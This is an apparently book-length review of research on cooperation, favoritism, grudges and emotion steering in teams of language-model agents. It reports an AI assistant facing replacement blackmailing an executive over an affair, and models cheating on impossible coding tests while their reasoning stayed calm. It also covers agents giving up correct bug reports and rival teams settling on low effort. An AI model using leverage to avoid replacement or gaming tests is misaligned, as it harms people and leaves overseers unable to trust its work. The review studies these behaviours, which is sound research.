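When the weights are public, one laboratory can train models from several developers together. *MAPoRL2* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) did this with a method called MAPoRL. Agents first answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own. Another model, the verifier, estimates the probability that each answer is correct.

The paper's main reward formula takes an agent's current score, adds the average of all agents' scores in each later turn, and divides by the number of turns counted. In the last turn, the reward is just the agent's own score. Suppose an agent's first answer in a two-turn discussion scores 0.4, and the two agents' revised answers score 0.9 and 0.7. The reward for the first answer is (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6, so an agent can earn a good reward for a poor first answer that helps its partner.

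This is a form of mixed reward. But the paper's listed training settings refer to a different formula, which counts only the agent's own current and later scores, so the agents may have learned from an individual reward.

Most of the experiments used copies of one model, Microsoft's Phi-3. Longer discussion made the copies more accurate only after training. Training improved their use of each other's answers, but not their ability to solve school mathematics questions alone. Without discussion, Phi-3 got 60.9% of questions right before training and 60.4% to 61.1% afterwards.

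Park and colleagues also trained two pairs of models from different developers, Phi-3 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 with Meta's Llama-3. Llama-3 was more than twice as large as either of the other two but weaker on its own. They report that joint training helped models of different ability work together, especially when the models had different strengths. They show these results only in a chart and compare the trained pairs with untrained mixed pairs, not with trained same-model pairs. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for joint training than for mixing models.

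One example shows how training can help. The models had to work out how many rows of five stars are on a flag with 76 stars, if the other rows are three rows of eight and two rows of six. Phi-3 miscounted the longer rows. Qwen2.5 counted them correctly but added rows of seven that were not in the question. After training, Phi-3 used the correct part of Qwen2.5's work and left out the mistake, and both models reached the right answer of eight. Without training, both models included the rows of seven in their second answers.

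Mixed teams are also harder to train because each model may need its own verifier. Park and colleagues tried to train a verifier built on one model using answers written by another, and the verifier failed to learn. They concluded that a verifier needs to come from the same base model as the answers it scores. Separate verifiers may give different scores to equally good answers, so a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing for two agents.

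The paper's abstract claims that training models individually is not enough for effective collaboration. The direct comparison behind this claim is a toy game without language models. Suppose that acting alone pays 0.6 per turn and collaborating pays 0.45, but if both agents collaborate in the first of two turns, each gets 1 in the second. The totals are then:

| First-turn choices | Agent's total |
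|---|---|
| Both collaborate | 0.45 + 1 = 1.45 |
| Only this agent collaborates | 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05 |
| This agent acts alone | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.20 |

With the paper's payoffs, an agent learning alongside a partner whose behavior is fixed does better by collaborating only if the partner collaborates more than 37.5% of the time. If the partner collaborates 20% of the time, the agent learns to act alone. If both agents learn together, the paper's theory predicts that they will settle on collaboration. In calculations for games of 10 and 20 turns, agents that learned together collaborated much more than an agent with a fixed partner, even when that partner collaborated 70% of the time.

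The fixed partner here acts at random and never responds, so it is a poor stand-in for a separately trained language model. A better test would train two language models separately on the same questions, pair them, and compare them with two trained together. Park and colleagues trained language models to imitate successful discussions, which lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

### Telling agents how alike they are

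An agent in a mixed team may also behave differently because of what it knows about its partner. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player in a prisoner's dilemma was to them, using a score from 0% to 100%. The other player in this part of the study was only a description, so there was no actual mixed team.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in 70% of its answers, but never at the highest similarity scores.

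Cooperation can make sense here even for a selfish agent, if it treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. In one version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players intend to defect, but the other will switch with probability *b* if this agent does. Switching then has an expected payoff of 2*b*, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection if *b* is above 0.5.

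Philosophers dispute this argument. According to causal decision theory, an agent should defect, because it should ignore the correlation unless its choice causes the other player's. GPT-5.4 mini often reasoned this way. Evidential decision theory allows the agent to take the correlation into account.

The models paid little attention to what the similarity score measured. Some cooperated when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable. Five models then received scores supposedly based on various tests, including coin tosses and dice rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised that the random scores meant nothing, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100%.

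Kundu and colleagues also had these five models, from four developers, play a two-player game with each other, using similarity scores calculated from the models' real answers to tests. The game paired different models but did not have them work as a team. The models cooperated most of the time when the scores came from moral questions, with an average payoff of 1.73, but hardly ever when the scores came from a difficult knowledge exam, with an average payoff of 1.02.

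Similarity scores are an unreliable way to encourage cooperation in mixed teams, and they worked much less well in games with more than two players. Under a fully shared reward they should be unnecessary, because an agent has nothing to gain by defecting. Similarity is also a disadvantage when an operator adds a reviewer from another developer to catch mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that models from different companies often make similar errors, so the reviewer may provide less independent checking than the operator expects.

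### Choosing members by how they play games

An operator who cannot train the models might test them before choosing which to put on a team. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) measured how 41 open-weight models behaved in six economic games, then had the models analyse data and write scientific reports under a shared budget. In each run, one model played every role, so these teams were not mixed.

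The table shows the change in a report's score, in percentage points, associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each kind of behavior in the games, after controlling for model size and results on standard tests.

| Behavior in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in a minimum-effort game | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| Contributions towards avoiding a shared loss | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
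| Amount taken in a team production game | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| Amount taken from a common pool | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 |
| Amount taken when players can punish each other | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
| Contributions to own group in a public goods game | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

The most consistent result is that models that took more in the team production game wrote worse reports on all three measures. But taking less is not always more cooperative, because each of the ten players uses what they take to do their part of the work, and the group earns its reward only if the work is good enough. Under the published rules, the group succeeds if all ten take 6 units and fails if all ten take 5.

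The public goods result also fits poorly with the idea that cooperative models make better teams. Models that gave more to their group wrote less accurate and less complete reports, although their quality scores were higher. The two common-pool measures have very large effects on quality in opposite directions, which often happens when a statistical model cannot separate two closely related measures. The data include 3,473 combinations of model and test conditions but only 41 models, and a model's behavior in the games is the same in every row of its data. The individual estimates are therefore probably less certain than the paper's narrow margins of error suggest.

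The games are still attractive as a quick first check, since playing all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific report. They would need separate testing for mixed teams, because a model may cooperate well with its own copies and badly with other models, as gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini did in the maze.

### Reward and team mix together

To find out whether shared reward works differently in mixed teams, an experiment has to vary both the reward and the team. None of the experiments described so far does this. The closest ones each vary one of the two:

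| Experiment | Teams | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Same-model and mixed pairs | One common goal |
| Jha and colleagues | Copies that share weights | Shared and individual, in training |
| Hansen and colleagues | Five models from three developers | Shared and individual goals, in the prompt |
| Ma and colleagues | Four models from four developers | Ordinary and competitive debate, in the prompt |

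Shared reward made a large difference for the copies in Jha and colleagues' number task, but a shared goal hardly changed the total activity of Hansen and colleagues' mixed group. The two experiments also used different tasks, and only the first changed any weights, so these results don't establish that mixing models weakens shared reward.

The number task would suit this comparison, since no agent can succeed without information from the others. Researchers could use three kinds of team: copies that share weights, copies that start from the same model but train separately, and open-weight models from different developers. They could train each kind once with shared reward and once with individual reward. If shared reward helped the second kind of team less than the first, separate weights would be the likely cause. If it helped the third kind even less, the mix of models would be the likely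 cause of the further drop. They would also need to measure each model's ability alone, because one weak member can make a mixed team do badly. For closed models, they could run a similar comparison with stated payoffs.

The deployed services described here, including GitHub's, also lack any public account of how a cross-developer team's agents are rewarded or what information about payoffs their prompts contain.

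## Competition between AI teams and the question of felt conflict

A rival group can make people cooperate more even when their payoffs stay the same. Bornstein and Erev explain this partly by motivation. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tests whether language models also cooperate more when their team has a rival.

### A tournament between two teams

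Six agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. The prompt called the choices "action a" and "action b" to avoid suggesting cooperation or betrayal. If both players chose action a, each got 3 points, and if both chose action b, each got 1. If they chose differently, the player who chose b got 5 and the other got nothing. Either player could end a match early and move on to the next opponent. Every five rounds, the model wrote a plan, criticised it and revised it.

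Tonini and Galke compared three conditions, based on Efferson and colleagues' theory that repeated play and competition between groups support cooperation best when combined. Under repeated play, there were no teams and every agent played every other agent. Under group competition, the agents formed two teams of three and played only against members of the other team, and the team with more points won. The combined condition kept this contest, but agents also played their teammates.

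The researchers ran each condition five times with each of three small models, and all six agents in a tournament used the same model. The table gives the share of cooperative choices. In the first round against a new opponent, the prompt omitted that opponent's name and team, so first-round choices show how agents treat a stranger.

| Model | Repeated play | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
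| Qwen3, all rounds | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Phi-4, all rounds | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Cogito, all rounds | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, first rounds | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Phi-4, first rounds | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Cogito, first rounds | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, as Tonini and Galke had predicted. Cogito cooperated most under group competition alone. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so it may not have been playing strategically. For Qwen3 and Phi-4, the gains across all rounds are larger than the reported margins of error, but those margins are probably too narrow because choices within a tournament influence each other and each condition had only five tournaments.

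Group competition alone made almost no difference to Qwen3's cooperation rate and gave Phi-4 its lowest rate. The paper therefore overstates its results when it describes competition between groups as essential for maintaining cooperation in both models, a description that Hansen and colleagues repeat.

### The goal changed along with the rival

The agents' prompts also set different goals in the three conditions. In repeated play, each agent's goal was the highest personal score. In group competition, it was the highest group score, defined as the sum of the members' points. The combined condition included both goals. Any difference in results between the conditions could therefore come from the presence of a rival, the goal or both.

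The goal alone could explain much of the result. Two teammates who both cooperate earn their group 6 points, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent that wants a high group score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does. This would be true even without another team. Cooperating with an opponent lowers the agent's score, and therefore its group's, by 1 or 2 points in that round.

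The conditions also differed in who played whom. Group competition had nine matches, all between opponents, while the combined condition had those nine plus six between teammates. If agents always cooperated with teammates and never with opponents, and all matches were equally long, the cooperation rate would be 0 under group competition and 6/15, or 0.40, in the combined condition. Phi-4's rates were 0.13 and 0.43. Tonini and Galke also found that most of the extra cooperation took place between teammates. They attribute this to the pressure of an external enemy, but the group-score goal would be expected to produce the same pattern without one.

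First-round cooperation has a similar problem. In the combined condition, two of an agent's five opponents were teammates, so a stranger had a 40% chance of being a teammate. That chance was zero under group competition. An agent that understood the schedule therefore had more reason to try cooperating with a stranger in the combined condition, even if beating the other team played no part in its choice.

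The experiment also measured cooperation in a game, not performance on a task. Tonini and Galke did not compare the teams' scores, because agents could leave matches early and so played different numbers of rounds. Each tournament used only one model, so the results don't show whether a rival team would help Copilot, Claude and Codex work together.

### Separating the goal from the rival

A clearer experiment would keep the same 15 matches but vary the agents' goal and the competition between teams separately. In half the prompts, each agent's goal would be to earn as many points as possible for itself, and in the other half, for its team. The prompts would drop the word "highest", which suggests a ranking. Within each half, some prompts would state that the team with more points wins, and others that nobody will compare the teams. Winning would earn no extra points, so the payoffs would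 stay the same.

The researchers would then count cooperation between teammates separately from cooperation between opponents. If teammates with the team goal cooperated 80% of the time with a contest and 50% without one, the contest would have added 30 percentage points. If they cooperated 80% of the time in both versions, it would have added nothing. The researchers could also give the same four prompts to teams that write software and measure the share of tests passed.

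A later experiment in Chen (2026), *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, comes close to this because it changed the other group's behavior but not the agents' goal. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided 10 points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Chen then added different continuations to each agent's record of the game. In one, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. In the control version, nothing notable happened.

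Across 15 OpenAI models, the attack had no general effect on how much agents favored their own group. Compared with the control version, GPT-4o favored its group by 2.4 points more and GPT-5.1 by 2.0 points less. Several models were already giving their own group every point they gave away, so their favoritism had little room to grow. Being robbed by a common enemy is also different from competing for a prize.

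### Taking sides

Felt conflict can make people act in ways that a conflict of interest does not explain. Their resentment can outlast the dispute. They may withhold help even when they lose by it, as suppliers in the Kenyan plant did, or work harder because they have a rival. An agent that feels nothing could still behave the same way if it gains from doing so, if it continues patterns it learned from human text, or if its prompt contains a record of what others did.

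Favoritism towards one's own group is useful for separating these causes, because people show it even when the groups are meaningless. Chen had an agent divide 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and measured how many more points the member of its own group received. When the agent could not keep any points, a group label alone often produced a difference of 6 to 9 points. When it could keep some, the label's typical effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 among models that had shown a large effect.

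The record of earlier rounds then mattered more than the label. To find out why, Chen gave the agents fabricated records. The table shows favoritism after ten rounds of each kind of behavior. A negative number means the agent favored the other group.

| Model | Each group favored itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
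| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Chen concludes that these agents have no fixed loyalty to their group and mostly copy what they have seen its members do. This copying can hide a tendency to take sides. In live games, GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly almost every time, so its record contained only even splits. But it readily took sides when the record showed others doing so. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favoritism towards its own.

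The size of these effects depends on the wording of the prompt, especially in weaker models. Rewriting the task in plain prose removed the effect of a live record on GPT-4.1 mini. In nine stronger models, the effect appeared under all four wordings that Chen tried.

In mixed teams, the models' names serve as ready-made labels. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families into groups with one common goal. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader. Each round, every agent cast a vote and sent a message to two others of its choice. The group succeeded if at least 75% voted for the same candidate within 20 rounds. No agent gained anything from electing a member of its own family.

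When the prompt named each agent's family, the group split into clusters that followed the names. The split disappeared when the researchers hid the names. When they gave agents false family names, the clusters followed those instead, and color names such as "teal" and "coral" also caused splits. The agents therefore seem to have responded to the labels rather than to any similarity between the underlying models.

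The splits harmed the work. Groups with visible family names used 55% more tokens on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. On difficult science questions, where the group submitted its elected leader's answer, nine-agent groups with visible family names were also 9% less likely to be right.

Agents may favor their own family without anything like loyalty. Agents that have to agree on a leader need some way to choose between otherwise similar candidates, and a family label gives them one. Each may have supported its own family because it reasonably guessed that the others would support that family too, which fails when different families guess differently. Chen's results also suggest that the effect may be smaller when favoritism directly disadvantages the agent, since an agent in the election lost nothing immediately by voting for its own family.

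Whatever the cause, the remedy does not require changing the rewards. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents but keeping the names in the software that assigns the work. The booking team's operator could call its agents "coder", "tester" and "reviewer". The experiments used open-weight models and simple voting tasks, so it is uncertain how much this would help Copilot, Claude and Codex.

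### Resentment and memory

Retaliation can be in an agent's interest while a game continues, as in the repeated games of *CoopEval*. Resentment is a better explanation than self-interest for punishment that continues after the dispute has ended. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that Akata and colleagues found stable levels of cooperation and spite in chat models across different repeated games.

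Chen tested this by adding five rounds in which two members of an agent's own group targeted it and the rest of the group went along. With 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the victim gave much less even to members who had done nothing to it. With most models, victims kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points instead of giving more to the other group. When a victim later chose between an offender and an uninvolved outsider, the offender received almost nothing. After 15 peaceful rounds, the stronger models still gave the offenders almost nothing, even if they had apologised or returned the points.

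The behavior that looks like a grudge depends entirely on the log in the frozen model's prompt. If an operator deletes the five hostile rounds, the model has nothing to retaliate for. A related test supports this. With group labels hidden, Chen gave the agent's familiar peers new names so that it could no longer connect them with the log. Favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models.

A grudge could also enter the weights if the model kept training. Suppose a tester's reward falls whenever it trusts a careless coder. Training would make the tester more suspicious, and it might then distrust a careful coder too, even with an empty log. Starting a new session would not correct this.

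Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the neural activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Representations of emotion mostly matched the text that the model was reading or about to write. But a language model can draw on earlier parts of its context at every step, so an old insult that is still in the context can continue to influence it.

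Deleting the log would also remove useful information about which agent is unreliable. Chen found a less drastic remedy, which is for the rest of the group to reprimand the offenders publicly. On 14 of 15 models, this did more to restore the victim's reported attachment to the group than an apology or repayment. With GPT-5.6 Terra, favoritism towards the group 15 rounds later was 2.3 points with no remedy, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. Chen sees this as further evidence that agents follow the group's norms, since a reprimand shows that the group rejects what the offenders did.

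### Harming oneself to harm another

People sometimes accept a loss to hurt someone they are angry with. A pure payoff-maximiser would do this only if it expected to recover the loss later. In Chen's experiment, an agent could keep the points it did not give away, so refusing points to an offender is weak evidence of spite.

Chen also let agents give up 1 of their 10 points to publicly disavow a member of their group who had cheated. Agents running on 14 of 15 OpenAI models did so 96–100% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 always did, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 12% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. When the rest of the group excused the cheater, the rate fell to 44% for GPT-4.1, 42% for GPT-4o and 8% for o3. Whether these agents gave up a point to condemn the cheater therefore depended heavily on what their group thought, and they may also have expected a better reputation in return.

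Researchers can look for something more like anger by changing a model's internal activity directly. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's activity on these stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This left a pattern specific to each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. They could then add a vector to the model's activity during another task, a technique called steering.

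Steering changed what the model preferred. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to calculate a chess-style rating for each activity. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's rating by 303 points on average. On the usual chess scale, a drop that large means the model would choose an activity 15% of the time instead of 50%. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the rating by 212 points.

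Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a test more relevant to spite. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced. It discovered that the executive replacing it was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Moderate steering towards anger made blackmail more common. With strong steering, the model told the whole company about the affair, losing its leverage.

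This resembles a person who acts in anger against their own interests. The result shows that the model has such a pattern and that it can change the model's behavior, but researchers had to strengthen the pattern artificially. The result doesn't show whether losing to another team would activate the pattern strongly enough to do so. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

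The results for smaller models are less consistent. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered small models towards six emotions in games including the prisoner's dilemma and a bargaining game. Steering changed the models' choices, but the effects were often unstable and sometimes opposite to the effects of the same emotions in people.

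Their method may also not have produced the intended emotions. They steered one layer of a Qwen2.5 model at a time and checked which emotion the model was most likely to report. At a steering strength of 1, "anger" was the most likely report for 20 of 88 layers and "fear" for none. The main experiments used similar strengths but steered many layers at once, which may have worked better.

### Effort against a rival

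A rival could make an agent work harder if winning carries a reward or if the model has learned from human text that contestants try harder. An agent that has lost narrowly several times could also infer that a little more work might be enough to win. The evidence is thin, because experiments on rivalry have mostly measured choices in games or the quality of text. To test the effect on effort, researchers could tell a coding team that another team is working on the same program, promise no prize, and count the tests the team runs and the files it checks.

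Pressure can also encourage cheating. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one example, activity along the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a solution that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The model cheated more often when steered towards desperation and less often when steered towards calm. In some cases its written reasoning stayed composed while it cheated, so an operator could not rely on the tone as a warning.

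A contest that makes an agent's situation look desperate might therefore lead it to take more shortcuts instead of working more carefully. This is a guess, because the tests gave agents impossible tasks rather than rivals. The damage in the debates where agents faced a threat of removal offers some support for it.

### Agreeing too soon

A person who is annoyed by a colleague's objection may defend their own position too long. An agent without such feelings could have the opposite problem and give way when it is right. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) summarises research in which language models did not defend factually correct arguments when contradicted. Ma and colleagues likewise suspected that a fair judge made their debating agents converge too early.

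Suppose the tester finds eight real bugs and the coder disputes all of them. If the tester withdraws four of its reports, four bugs it had found reach the client. The team's discussion would look friendly, and a reader of its log would see no conflict.

Agreement can also undermine competition between teams. In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) had 24 copies of GPT-4 choose numbers from 0 to 100, with a dollar for whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. Their choices varied widely without discussion but became more similar after it, although nothing in the prompt told the agents to cooperate. Choosing similar numbers can be a good strategy, because if everyone chooses 33, the target is 22 and all the players tie and win.

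*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studied two economic games, one about sharing a network and one in which competing firms decide how much to produce. Agents tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and the game was not zero-sum. In the production game, cooperation would normally mean that the firms produce less and customers pay more.

An operator who sets two AI teams against each other has reason to control communication between them. If the teams can talk and a tie rewards both, they may settle for a tie at a low level of effort. A contest works better if the teams cannot communicate and neither gains from both lowering the quality of their work. The contest would not stop a tester from giving way to the coder on its own team. Rewarding the tester for each bug that later checks confirm might prevent this.

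### Payoffs or human patterns

According to one view, agents respond only to their payoffs and information. An agent retaliates when retaliation is likely to improve its result, and stops when it is not. Anger and pride have no separate role, so an operator who sets the right rewards and controls what each agent knows does not need to manage feelings.

The other view is that models reproduce human rivalry because they learned from people's writing. A prompt that describes a contest may lead a model to boast, show loyalty or seek revenge, because human accounts of contests often go on to describe such behavior. The model need not feel anything to do this, and a developer could strengthen or weaken the behavior through further training.

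The two views agree about many ordinary cases, such as cooperation among teammates who share a reward. They make different predictions when payoffs and relevant information stay the same:

| Change to the experiment | If only payoffs and information matter | If models reproduce human rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a rival team but offer no prize | No change | More help for teammates and more effort |
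| Let a victim pay to punish an offender in a known final round | The victim never pays | The victim often pays |
| Describe the same loss as an insult instead of an accounting entry | No change | More retaliation |
| Hide meaningless team names | No change | Less favoritism |

A strict version of the first view is hard to defend. In Chen's one-off decisions, an agent interested only in its own points would have kept all ten, but after ten rounds of shared history, most models kept fewer than three. The effects of steering are also hard to explain by payoffs, since the model's choices changed while its options stayed the same. A weaker version could still be true if agents pursue some other goal that developers have trained into them, such as being fair or helpful, rather than their own points.

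The second view has some direct support. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which models expressed hostility towards political opponents much as people do. But the evidence on emotion is unsettled. Their survey cites the same work by Mozikov and colleagues as evidence both that emotional effects on models' decisions resemble those in people and that they differ.

Chen's models also lacked several human reactions. People often judge a cheat from their own group more harshly than an outsider who cheats, but many of the models were more lenient towards their own group. An attack from outside did not generally increase favoritism, and the agents stopped favoring their own group when their record showed it treating everyone equally. *Avalon-M1*'s model likewise spent less against a rival team late in training than early on.

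Copying observed behavior explains Chen's results better than either view does. Humans copy too, but this explanation leads to a different prediction about rivalry. A team would become hostile after reading a log of hostile acts and stay cooperative after reading a log of cooperation, whatever the prompt said about winning. An experimenter could test this by pairing a prompt that describes a fierce contest with a log of friendly play, and a prompt that describes a friendly exercise with a log of sabotage.

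The answer probably also depends on the model. Most OpenAI models in Chen's experiment paid to condemn a cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. A team that mixed them could include one agent that responds to a teammate's misconduct at a loss to itself and another that does not respond, even if both have the same reward and see the same log.
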